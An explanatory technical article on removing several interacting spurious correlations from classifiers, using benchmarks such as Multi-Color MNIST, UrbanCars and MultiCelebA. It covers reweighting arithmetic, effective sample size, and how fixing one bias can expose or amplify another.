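# Removing several interacting spurious correlations from a model: why methods built for one bias struggle, and what remains after treatment

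## What it means for a model to have several biases

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. In those examples, a feature may often appear with a label without being part of what the label means. Most photographs of cows, for instance, show grass. This is a spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on it fails on pictures where the correlation doesn't hold. Most research has dealt with one misleading feature at a time, but real data often contain several, and correcting for one can make a model rely more on another. Much of what researchers know about this comes from small image datasets with two misleading features, which the researchers often added themselves.

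### A digit dataset with two planted colours

*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, which has since become a standard test for several biases at once. The dataset takes the handwritten digits of MNIST and fills the left half of each black background with one colour and the right half with another. Each digit has its own pair of colours. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) list the pairs in *How I Met Your Bias*. For example, 0 has red on the left and light blue on the right, and 1 has yellow and dark blue. In the main version, the left colour matches the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%. A colour that does not match is picked at random from the colours of the other nine digits.

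The task is to read the digit. A bias, or spurious attribute, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. This dataset has two biases, the left colour and the right colour. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a model, that uses a bias in place of the intended features, such as "red on the left, therefore 0". A bias is a property of the data, and a model may well ignore it rather than learn a shortcut from it. A bias label is an annotation stating which value of a bias an example has.

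An example is aligned with a bias when it has the attribute that usually goes with its label, and conflicting when it does not. Two biases give four groups, with the left colour first in each pair. Li and colleagues measured the accuracies below for a small network with no correction for bias.

| Group | What a 0 looks like | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| aligned-aligned | red left, light blue right | 100.0% |
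| aligned-conflicting | red left, another colour right | 97.1% |
| conflicting-aligned | another colour left, light blue right | 27.5% |
| conflicting-conflicting | another colour on both sides | 5.2% |

The last row shows the double-conflicting group, by far the rarest in the training data. Accuracy there is 5.2%, worse than the 10% expected from random guessing, so the colours are misleading the network.

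Unbiased accuracy, the average of the group accuracies with each group counted equally, is 57.4% here. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, is 5.2%. On a test set with the same skew as the training set, the same network would score about 99%, which would hide the problem. The gap also appears in photographs. In *BiasEdit* (2026), where the biases were gender and age, an uncorrected model told smiling celebrities from unsmiling ones with 96.6% accuracy on data skewed like its training set, but with only 46.9% accuracy on its worst group.

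Authors define the groups differently, which matters when comparing scores. In Multi-Color MNIST each group contains all ten digits, while other benchmarks also split the groups by label. A related quantity, bias amplification, is how much more strongly an attribute is linked to a label in a model's predictions than in the data. Roos and colleagues study it in image generators. A generator would amplify the bias if, for example, 90% of the training images of a digit had its usual colour but 95% of the generated ones did.

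Bias in this sense is statistical and distinct from the unfair treatment of people. A network that identifies digits by their backgrounds is severely biased but treats nobody unfairly. Conversely, a city could buy a face-matching system that works equally well on every face and uses no spurious cue, then install it only in the neighbourhoods of one ethnic minority. That would be unfair even though the model has no statistical bias. The two overlap when the misleading feature is a trait of people. In an example from Roos and colleagues, most of the surgeons pictured are men and most of the nurses are women, so a female surgeon is a conflicting example and the model is more likely to get her wrong. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that such biases generally come from skewed data, without anyone intending to discriminate.

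### Why plain training picks up such cues

Plain training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average loss on the training data, with no correction for bias. The loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct label. The average doesn't distinguish predictions based on a digit's shape from predictions based on its background. A rule that uses only the left colour is correct on 99% of the training images, so it removes most of the loss, and little remains to train the network to use shapes.

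How much accuracy remains when colour no longer predicts the digit depends on how many training images are exceptions to the match. De Moura Matos and colleagues used standard training on a version of Biased MNIST with a single background colour, then tested the networks on images whose colour matched the digit only 10% of the time, the chance rate. Accuracy was 88.9% when 99% of training images matched, 75.1% at 99.5%, 66.1% at 99.7%, and 10.0%, or chance level, at 99.9%. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) gives the size of Biased MNIST as 60,000 images. In a set that size, a 99.9% match leaves 60 exceptions.

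Frequency is only part of the explanation, because networks also tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) observed this in a network trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. They separated the bird from the background in training images and recorded the network's response to each part every few epochs. The response to the background settled much faster than the response to the bird.

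They also derive a condition for when this happens, in an idealised network with two possible labels. Write c for the strength of the intended feature, s for the strength of the bias and a for the share of aligned examples. The network learns the bias first when

s × (2a − 1) > c

The factor 2a − 1 is zero when the bias matches the label half the time, which is chance with two labels, and one when it always matches. So a weak but very consistent cue can outweigh a stronger, less consistent one.

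With several biases, the pulls add. Early training makes the model worse on an example exactly when the combined pull of the biases the example contradicts exceeds c plus the combined pull of the biases it is aligned with. Suppose two biases are each 0.6 times as strong as the intended feature and have the ratios of Multi-Color MNIST. The left bias then has a pull of 0.59 and the right bias 0.54, against 1 for the intended feature, so neither outweighs it alone. On an example that contradicts both, their combined pull is 1.13, so early training makes the model worse. On an example that contradicts only one, the two pulls nearly cancel.

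The formula correctly predicts the order of the four accuracies in the table, but not their sizes. When the colours are equally strong, it predicts nearly equal accuracy for the two middle groups, but in the experiment they are 70 points apart. The theorem covers only the start of training and assumes a separate part of the network for each feature, so it is probably best read as an explanation of why the model does so badly on double-conflicting examples.

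### The usual remedies, and the assumption of one bias

There are five common kinds of remedy.

- Reweighting multiplies the loss of examples from rare groups so that they count for more, typically in inverse proportion to the size of the group. GroupDRO, the best-known group-robust method, instead keeps adding weight to whichever group the model is doing worst on; both need bias labels.
- Some methods guess the bias labels from early mistakes, since a briefly trained model tends to get aligned examples right and conflicting ones wrong; a label guessed by a model is a pseudo-label. JTT (Just Train Twice) retrains from scratch with extra weight on the first model's errors, while LfF (Learning from Failure) takes its weights from a deliberately biased companion network.
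- Last-layer retraining keeps what a plainly trained network has learned up to its final layer. It then refits that layer alone on data in which every group is the same size.
- Targeted augmentation adds conflicting examples that the data lack. *BiasEdit* does this by detecting the attributes that go with each label and editing images to break the link.
- Pruning switches off some units of a trained network, in the hope that the bias depends mainly on those, and what is left is a subnetwork. De Moura Matos and colleagues leave the remaining weights alone at first and then, as an option, apply finetuning, which is further training of those weights.

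Researchers developed most of these methods on data with one bias. An early example is the Colored MNIST dataset from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), which assigns one colour to each digit. Waterbirds, the source of the bird pictures above, consists of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Fazla and Hashemi count 4,555 training images in which bird and background agree and 240 in which they do not. The other standard dataset is CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no annotations. The usual task is to predict whether the person is blond, and the bias is perceived gender, because most of the blond people in the dataset are women. In tests by Li and colleagues, a classifier with standard training averaged 79.8% accuracy over the four combinations of hair and gender, and 37.9% on the worst one.

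Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* that methods with and without bias labels both assume the data contain a single type of bias. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023) had also observed that most studies discussed only one. With one bias, every example is either aligned or conflicting, so a method can simply give the conflicting ones more weight. With two, an image can conflict with the left colour and be aligned with the right, so giving it more weight counteracts one bias while reinforcing the other. Training only on examples that conflict with both avoids this, but Kim and colleagues warn that there are so few of them that a model will overfit to those images instead of learning the task.

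Li and colleagues called the one-bias setting an oversimplification, with good reason. They cite Lang and colleagues, who found that gender classifiers relied on features including lipstick, eyebrow thickness and nose width. The problem also occurs outside image models. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) jointly treats a preference for long answers and a preference for sycophantic ones in reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training.

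### Three ways for biases to combine

The simplest case is when biases are independent given the label. Among Multi-Color MNIST images of one digit, knowing the left colour doesn't help predict whether the right colour is the one usually paired with that digit. Red on the left and light blue on the right occur together across the whole training set only because both are paired with 0. With independence, the share of each group is simply the product of two known ratios, which De Moura Matos and colleagues rely on to set their group weights. Planted biases are usually independent in this way by design, but there is no reason to expect this of biases in real photographs.

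Lipstick and heavy make-up are a likely example of biases that stay correlated even within one label. Li and colleagues trained gender classifiers on CelebA and scored them against both attributes. For lipstick, plain training gave 86.6% on average over the groups and 53.9% on the worst group. Women in heavy make-up are presumably wearing lipstick too, so the two attributes should mostly appear or disappear together among women. Women with neither will then be more common than if the attributes were independent, and women with exactly one will be rarer. Giving extra weight to women without lipstick therefore also gives extra weight to women without heavy make-up, so correcting for one bias may partly correct for the other. But with few examples that separate the two attributes, it is hard to tell which one the model uses.

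Masking concerns a model's visible behaviour rather than the distribution of its data. One bias masks another when the model's dependence on the second becomes visible only after the first is gone. Even independent biases can do this, as in Multi-Color MNIST. After plain training, a wrong colour on the right lowers the network's accuracy by only 2.9 points as long as the left colour is correct. Since the left colour is correct in 99% of the training images, someone testing on similar images would conclude that the right colour hardly matters.

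Li and colleagues then applied LfF to the same data. In the order of the table, the accuracies were 99.6%, 4.7%, 98.6% and 5.1%. Averaged over the right colour, the model scored about 52% whether or not the left colour matched, so judged by the left colour alone, the treatment worked perfectly. But averaged over the left colour, the model scored 99% when the right colour matched and 5% when it did not. Unbiased accuracy fell from 57.4% to 52.0%.

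Throughout training, LfF's companion network identified images whose left colour didn't match the digit with 100% accuracy, but did no better than chance on those whose right colour didn't match. LfF therefore gave extra weight to images with a mismatched left colour, and in about 95% of those the right colour still matched the digit. On that mixture, the left colour loses most of its value for predicting the digit, while the right colour keeps nearly all of its own. When Li and colleagues set both ratios to 95%, the colour that the companion network found first varied with the random seed.

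Bias labels do not remove the difficulty, because someone still has to decide which attributes to label. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, caution that the annotated attributes may differ from the shortcuts a model uses. A tester who picks attributes from the errors of a model trained without debiasing will tend to miss a masked bias, because it causes few errors at that stage.

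## Counting the examples that contradict each bias

Reweighting can only use examples that contradict a bias if the training data already contain them. Each additional bias divides these examples into smaller groups, and the smallest group needs the largest weights. With two or three strong biases, a few dozen images can have a large share of the influence on training. Anyone with bias labels can check for this before training by counting the examples in each group.

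### The arithmetic for two colours

Suppose Multi-Color MNIST uses all 60,000 MNIST training images. With the usual ratios of 99% and 95%, and the two colours independent given the digit, the double-conflicting group, whose images contradict both biases, makes up 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05% of the data, or about 30 images. The actual count may be lower, because *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) describes a similar dataset that keeps 5,000 of the images for validation, which would make every group a twelfth smaller.

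Groups count equally when the number of images times the weight per image is the same for every group. Each image's weight is therefore one divided by its group's share of the images. De Moura Matos and colleagues use these weights for the dataset.

| Group | Share | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| aligned-aligned | 94.05% | 56,430 | 1.06 |
| aligned-conflicting | 4.95% | 2,970 | 20.2 |
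| conflicting-aligned | 0.95% | 570 | 105 |
| conflicting-conflicting | 0.05% | 30 | 2,000 |

Thirty double-conflicting images is an average of three per digit. If each image's colours are drawn at random, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one digit has none.

A standard measure of what such unequal weights cost is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

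The formula comes from setting the variance of a weighted average equal to that of a plain average of m examples, then solving for m. If every example has the same variance v, the weighted average has variance v × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)², and the plain average has variance v / m. The result is the full number of examples when all weights are equal, and close to one when a single example has nearly all the weight.

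The weights in the table sum to 240,000, with 60,000 from each group. Each group contributes 60,000 times its weight to the sum of squares, which is about 127.6 million, and 94% of that comes from the 30 double-conflicting images. The effective sample size is therefore about 450, out of 60,000. Correcting for the left colour alone would leave about 2,400, and correcting for the right colour alone 11,400.

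This number describes the noise in a weighted average and doesn't predict accuracy. The network still learns what a 7 looks like from the other images, but only 30 images train it to use the shape when both colours are wrong.

### What happens with more biases

With k biases there are 2 to the power k groups, or more if the groups are also split by label. When the biases are independent and each matches the label with probability p, the rarest group has a share of (1 − p) to the power k. Each bias also multiplies the effective sample size by 4p(1 − p). For 60,000 images and biases that each match the label 95% of the time, this gives:

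| Biases | Groups | Images expected in the rarest group | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,000 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2,166 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 412 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.4 | 78 |

With four biases the rarest group is probably empty. No weight can help then, and the 78 in the last row is only nominal.

Kim and colleagues built the MultiCelebA benchmark from CelebA. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, and the biases are gender and age. Of the 66,952 training images, 150 contradict both biases: 110 older men with high cheekbones and 40 young women without them. Weighting the four groups equally gives an effective sample size of about 2,200. Kim and colleagues discarded images to make the skew stronger than in CelebA itself.

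They also added a third bias, whether the mouth is slightly open, which cut the share of images that contradict every bias from 0.22% to 0.07%. A third bias as strong as gender or age would have cut it to about 0.01%, so the formula can't replace counting. As they added more biases, some groups often had no images. They considered this especially serious for test data, because nobody can measure a model's accuracy on those groups.

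Discarding images instead of weighting them runs into the same limit. Last-layer retraining needs groups of equal size, so the smallest group limits the size of all the others. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that several biases may make this problem more severe. On Multi-Color MNIST, the balanced set would have 120 images. However, the study also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who invented the method, as saying that a small balanced set is enough to noticeably reduce reliance on a bias. This claim is more plausible when a few hundred images are left than when each group has only three images per digit.

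### Why heavy weights lead to memorisation

A large weight makes a network fit an image but doesn't determine how the network fits it. There are 81 ways for both colours to be wrong for a given digit, since each side can have the colour of any of the other nine digits. Three images of a 7 show at most three of these. A network can get all three right by learning that these particular colour pairs mean 7, or by picking up some oddity in the handwriting, but neither helps with the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 78.

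Once the network is confident about an image, the loss on it is close to zero, so weighting it 2,000 times as heavily has little effect. Before that point, the large weight makes training erratic. Li and colleagues trained on batches of 256 images. At that size, about one batch in eight would contain a double-conflicting image, which would typically carry more weight than the other 255 combined.

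Kim and colleagues found that, under plain training on MultiCelebA, the small groups had a higher loss than the large ones in both training and testing. When they minimised the average of the group losses, so that each group counted equally, the gap between training and test loss varied with group size, which they attributed to memorisation in the smaller groups. A low training loss on the double-conflicting group is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped using the biases.

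This is a particular problem for GroupDRO, which sets group weights by training loss. The double-conflicting groups had low training losses early on, so GroupDRO reduced their weight. A strong penalty on large network weights, which limits memorisation, had worked for single biases, but Kim and colleagues found it insufficient here. Group weights still helped in their tests on Multi-Color MNIST, raising double-conflicting accuracy from 20.8% to 37.1%.

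### Balancing each bias separately

The four-group weights also don't fully remove the left-colour bias. They give half of the total weight to images whose left colour matches the digit, so predicting the digit from the left colour alone is still right half the time on the reweighted data, compared with a tenth of the time for random guessing among ten digits.

For datasets with a single colour, De Moura Matos and colleagues use a stricter rule. They require the weights to average one, and to be equal when the colour matches at the chance rate. With ten digits and a share ρ of aligned images, aligned images get a weight of 1/(10ρ) and conflicting ones get 9/(10(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.99 the weights are 0.10 and 90, and the colour then matches in a tenth of the weighted data. Applying the same rule to both colours of Multi-Color MNIST would put 81% of the total weight on the 30 double-conflicting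 images and reduce the effective sample size to about 46.

It is tempting to avoid the tiny groups by balancing each bias on its own and ignoring the combinations. The trouble is that the combination can still predict the label. Imagine 200 bird photographs in which both the background and the light might mislead a classifier:

| Background and light | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| land, daylight | 40 | 10 |
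| land, dusk | 10 | 40 |
| water, daylight | 10 | 40 |
| water, dusk | 40 | 10 |

Fifty landbirds and fifty waterbirds appear over land, and the same numbers appear over water, in daylight and at dusk. Neither background nor lighting predicts the bird by itself. But a neural network can learn to combine them, guessing "landbird" for land in daylight or water at dusk and "waterbird" otherwise, which is right in 160 of the 200 cases.

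Removing it requires joint balance, meaning that each row has the same share of both labels. For k yes-or-no biases, separate balance requires k conditions per label, while joint balance requires 2 to the power k, minus one. With 20 biases, the number of conditions per label rises from 20 to more than a million. If the biases are independent given the label, multiplying the separate weights produces joint balance, but the weights are as extreme as before. An example with a wrong left colour (weight 100) and a wrong right colour (weight 20) gets a weight of 2,000.

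### Reweighting against thousands of words

The gap between separate and joint balance is hardest to close in text, because every word is a potential bias. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tried to balance thousands of words at once. They chose two tasks in which no single word should predict the label. These were spotting duplicate questions and natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. But in SNLI, a standard inference dataset, 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" are labeled "contradiction" and only 13 have another label.

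Their method gives every training example a non-negative weight, and the weights sum to one. For each word, the weights should make all labels equally common among the examples that contain it. An optimiser looks for weights that minimise the squared deviations from this target, and training then multiplies each example's loss by its weight. The target covers almost every word that appears at least 100 times, which is between 3,770 and 6,854 words depending on the dataset.

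The procedure worked on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, MNLI, the words were already nearly balanced and the procedure made them less so, so Serrano and colleagues went on without it. The table shows the average gap between the label shares among examples with a given word and the shares expected if the word were uninformative. The last column gives this gap for 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words.

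| Dataset | Words balanced | Gap for single words | Gap for word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

To test whether models still relied on single words, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most associated with each label. They compared a model's accuracy on test examples where such a word appeared with its usual label to its accuracy on examples where the word appeared with an unusual label. They then used a permutation test to find how likely it was that accuracy would be at least this much higher for the usual labels if the errors were random.

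For RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, that probability was at most about 10⁻²³ on SNLI before reweighting and about 10⁻¹⁴ after. On duplicate questions it rose from at most about 10⁻¹⁷ to between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻⁵, depending on the random seed. Even after reweighting, both results are very strong evidence of bias. On QNLI the evidence was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterwards. Accuracy on the validation data changed by only about one point.

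The remaining bias might have come from pretraining, so the researchers also trained smaller networks from scratch, one for each dataset and weighting. All of these were clearly biased, even on QNLI, and on duplicate questions the evidence of bias was stronger after reweighting. These p-values show that a bias exists, but they don't measure how much it lowers accuracy, and they depend on the size of the test set. The change from 10⁻²³ to 10⁻¹⁴ therefore can't be read as a percentage reduction in bias.

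Serrano and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, some examples with unusual labels may be of poor quality. The premises in SNLI are descriptions of photographs, which rarely establish what somebody's "favorite" thing is, so the word nearly always appears with the label "neither" and the exceptions may be odd. Second, the unusual examples are less varied, however much weight they are given. Third, the word pairs may reintroduce the bias.

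The word "nobody" shows how the last two are connected. Exact balance over three labels would require the 13 exceptions to have twice the total weight of the 2,368 contradictions, or about 364 times as much per example. The 2,381 examples would then have an effective sample size of about 29 at best. Any phrase that occurs in those 13 examples becomes a strong clue to their labels. The optimiser had no condition on pairs, so nothing prevented this. Adding pairs to the list would only move the problem to longer phrases, and Serrano and colleagues doubt that balancing features of every length at once is feasible. They did not test whether the models use the pairs, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis. They also worked only with short English texts.

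They concluded that changing the weights of existing data may not be enough, and that methods may have to act on the model instead. A year later, Kim and colleagues found memorisation in image classifiers, which supports the explanation about variety but has no bearing on word pairs. De Moura Matos and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining group weights with pruning on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.6% to 80.4%. But they had merged eight kinds of sensitive mention into a single bias, so there were only four groups to balance.

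### What to count before choosing a method

In the steps below, a cell is one combination of a label and a value for every known bias.

1. For each bias, count the aligned and conflicting examples within each label.
2. Count the examples in every cell, and compare the counts with what the separate shares would give if multiplied together. A large difference means that the biases are correlated within a label.
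3. Compute the effective sample size for equal weighting. This is the square of the number of cells, divided by the sum of one over each cell's size.
4. Repeat the counts for the validation and test data.
5. Look through the smallest cells by hand for wrong labels and near-duplicates.

There is no agreed minimum cell size, but the 150 double-conflicting images in MultiCelebA were few enough for a network to memorise. When a cell is that small or smaller, collecting more examples of that exact combination is usually the best remedy. Adding 30 double-conflicting digits to Multi-Color MNIST would nearly double its effective sample size, whereas adding 30,000 aligned digits would barely change it.

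If new data can't be collected, merging related biases, as in CivilComments, puts more examples in each cell. However, a model can then do well on the merged group while failing on one of its parts.

Another option is to cap the weights. Limiting the weight of each double-conflicting image to 105, the weight used for the next-rarest group, would raise the effective sample size from 450 to about 4,200. But the double-conflicting images' share of the total weight would fall from 25% to under 2%, so misclassifying them would again add little to the training loss.

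If a cell has no training examples, there is nothing to weight or resample. If it has no test examples either, any claim that the model is free of these biases should state that this combination was not tested.

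## Testing whether a fix for one bias strengthens another

When LfF corrected for the left colour in Multi-Color MNIST, accuracy collapsed on digits where only the right colour was wrong. Either the network had started to give the right colour more weight, in which case the fix did new damage, or it had already given the right colour that much weight and the left colour had hidden the effect. In the second case the fix was sound but incomplete, and treating the right-colour bias too should complete it.

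In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the best-known test of whether fixing one bias strengthens another, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) evaluated more than a dozen methods and concluded that mitigating one shortcut amplifies others. Their results are strong evidence that accuracy can collapse on images that contradict an untreated bias, but much weaker evidence that models rely on that bias more than they did before.

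### A car dataset with two planted biases

Li, Evtimov and colleagues built their UrbanCars dataset around the task of telling urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. They pasted each car onto a photographed scene and put a smaller object to its right. The scenes are either urban, such as alleys and crosswalks, or country, such as forest roads. The objects are also either urban, such as fireplugs and stop signs, or country, such as cows.

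The 8,000 training images are split evenly between the two car types. The background matches the car type in 95% of them, and the object independently matches it in 95%. Both match in 7,220 images, only the object matches in 380, only the background matches in another 380, and neither matches in 20. The test images have no such skew.

The starting point for the scores is ordinary accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. Three gaps then measure how far accuracy drops below that figure:

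- the background gap, on images where only the background is wrong
- the object gap, on images where only the object is wrong
- the both-cues gap, on images where both are wrong

Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced the gaps because worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the images in which both cues are wrong, so it can't show which bias is responsible for the errors.

With plain training, ResNet-50, a standard image network, had an ordinary accuracy of 97.6%. The background gap was 15.3 points, the object gap 11.2 and the both-cues gap 69.2. The both-cues gap is far larger than the other two combined because, when only one cue is wrong, the network can still use the other.

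### Correcting with labels for one bias

In practice, people often have labels for one bias and don't know about the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues simulated this by giving four methods labels for only one bias, to use for training and for deciding when to stop. The methods were GroupDRO, last-layer retraining, subsampling and domain-independent training. Subsampling discards images until all labelled groups are the same size. Domain-independent training learns a separate output layer for each value of the labelled bias and combines them at test time.

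All figures below are averages over six runs. A negative gap means that accuracy on those images was higher than ordinary accuracy.

| Labels used | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Both-cues gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| background | plain training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| background | GroupDRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| background | domain-independent | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
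| background | subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| background | last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| object | plain training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
| object | GroupDRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| object | domain-independent | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| object | subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| object | last-layer retraining | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

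(Plain training used the labels only to decide when to stop.)

In all eight cases, the method reduced the gap for the labelled bias and widened the gap for the other, so testing only the labelled bias would have missed the harm. With background labels, GroupDRO cut the background gap from about 15 points to 4, while the object gap grew from 11 to 27. Subsampling on objects widened the background gap from about 15 points to 60.

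However, the both-cues gap shrank in all eight cases. Converted to accuracy, this is a rise from about 29% correct on images with both cues wrong to between 31% and 70%. The fixes therefore helped on the hardest images but hurt on some easier ones.

### Correcting with labels for both

The same methods did much better with labels for both biases.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Both-cues gap |
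|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| domain-independent | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

No gap widened. Domain-independent training nearly closed all three but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.6 points. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the background and the object will be unreliable after deployment, but not if new images will have the same skew as the training set.

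Subsampling leaves small gaps but misclassifies more than a quarter of ordinary images, which is why gaps need to be read together with accuracy. Two labelled biases and two car types make eight groups, and the smallest has only about 10 images, so subsampling keeps about 10 images from each group, or about 80 of the 8,000.

Last-layer retraining used a similarly small balanced set here and correctly classified only about 45% of images in which both cues were misleading. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, rebuilt UrbanCars and instead refitted the last layer on validation data, which had 125 images in every group. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 20.0% for plain training. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the result was most likely better because more images contradicted both biases.

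### Does the untreated bias gain weight?

A gap can widen without any change in weight. Suppose a network adds up points from three cues. The background adds 4 points if it indicates the correct car type and subtracts 4 if it indicates the wrong one. The object adds or subtracts 3 in the same way. The car itself adds between 0 and 4 points, spread evenly over the images, because some cars are easier to recognise than others. The network is right when the total is above zero.

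Now remove the background from the score and leave everything else alone.

| Image | Score before | Correct before | Score after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both cues right | car + 7 | 100% | car + 3 | 100% |
| only background wrong | car − 1 | 75% | car + 3 | 100% |
| only object wrong | car + 1 | 100% | car − 3 | 25% |
| both cues wrong | car − 7 | 0% | car − 3 | 25% |

The object contributes 3 points both before and after the change. Before the change, a correct background outweighed a wrong object. Afterwards, a wrong object determines the prediction unless the car is very recognisable. Accuracy falls by 75 percentage points on images with only the object wrong and rises by 25 on images with both cues wrong, the same pattern as in UrbanCars.

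The improvement on images with both cues wrong limits how much the object's weight can have grown, but it doesn't rule out growth. In the example, accuracy on these images rises after the fix as long as the object contributes less than 4 points, the most the car can contribute. If the object's weight grew from 3 to 3.5, accuracy would still rise from 0% to 12.5%.

The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of the weights. If the score is the sum of three contributions plus normally distributed noise, each group's accuracy determines how many standard deviations its average score is above or below zero, and comparing the groups gives the contribution of each cue. Accuracy on images with both cues right can be calculated from the ordinary accuracy, which is a weighted average of the accuracies of all four groups. The results below are in standard deviations of the noise.

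| Labels used | Method | Car | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | plain training | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| background | GroupDRO | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| background | domain-independent | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| background | subsampling | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| background | last-layer retraining | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| object | GroupDRO | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| object | domain-independent | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
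| object | subsampling | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| object | last-layer retraining | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In seven of the eight cases, the untreated bias kept about the same weight as before. In one of these, domain-independent training with background labels more than doubled the object gap, although the object's estimated contribution fell slightly. In the eighth case, subsampling on objects, the background's contribution rose by about 40% and the car's fell by a third. Subsampling kept only about 800 images, which may have been enough to learn the backgrounds but not the cars.

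This estimate is not in the paper, and it is only approximate because it uses averages over runs and can't distinguish a larger weight from less noise. But the assumption that the cues add up fits reasonably well, since under plain training the background contributes a similar amount when the object is right (0.76) and when it is wrong (0.82). For methods that use bias labels, the data therefore mostly support the second explanation, that the treated bias had been masking the other one.

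### Removing biases one at a time

Alavi derives the same effect for linear classifiers. If the biases are independent given the label, as in UrbanCars, the best weight for each cue depends only on how reliable that cue is. In logistic regression, a cue that is right with probability p contributes log(p / (1 − p)) to the score, which is 2.94 for the biases in UrbanCars, where p is 0.95. Making the background random reduces its contribution to zero and leaves the object's at 2.94. An object that indicates the wrong class then outweighs the car unless the car is a cue that is right more than 95% of the time.

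Removing a bias causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified exactly when the bias pointed to the right label in that group and the group's score was no larger than the bias's contribution. In the worst group, every remaining bias points to the wrong label, so removing any of them always raises that group's score. In this model, a partial fix can therefore cause some groups to be misclassified, but it never lowers worst-group accuracy.

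Alavi tested these predictions on pictures of cats and dogs with four added biases: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each matched the label 95% of the time. Because the biases were separate layers, Alavi could randomize any of them in the training images without changing the animal. The experiment covered all 16 combinations of biases to remove and, at test time, all 16 combinations of biases matching or contradicting the label.

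Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% with no bias removed to 70.9% with all four removed. Each of 512 comparisons measured how removing one more bias changed accuracy on one test group. The change was significant in 72.5% of them, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of 97.6% of the significant changes. When the newly removed bias had favored the correct label and a remaining bias favored a wrong one, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

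Removing a bias was predicted to make no difference to groups in which all the wrong cues were already gone, but accuracy in those groups fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to animals that the network couldn't recognise without other cues and had been classifying correctly because of the remaining biases.

Alavi removed four of eight biases, but this did not protect the model against the other four. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only untreated cues were wrong. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such images and rose in none.

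The effect was smaller on bird photographs with two biases: a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time.

| Bias removed | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| both | – | – | 98.2% |

Each fix lowered performance by 4 to 6 points on images that contradicted the other bias, but raised it by at least 19 points on the worst group. Performance changed in the same directions for CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions, whether Alavi retrained the whole network or only a final layer. CLIP dates from 2021, so this result provides little evidence about current models that can generate text about an image.

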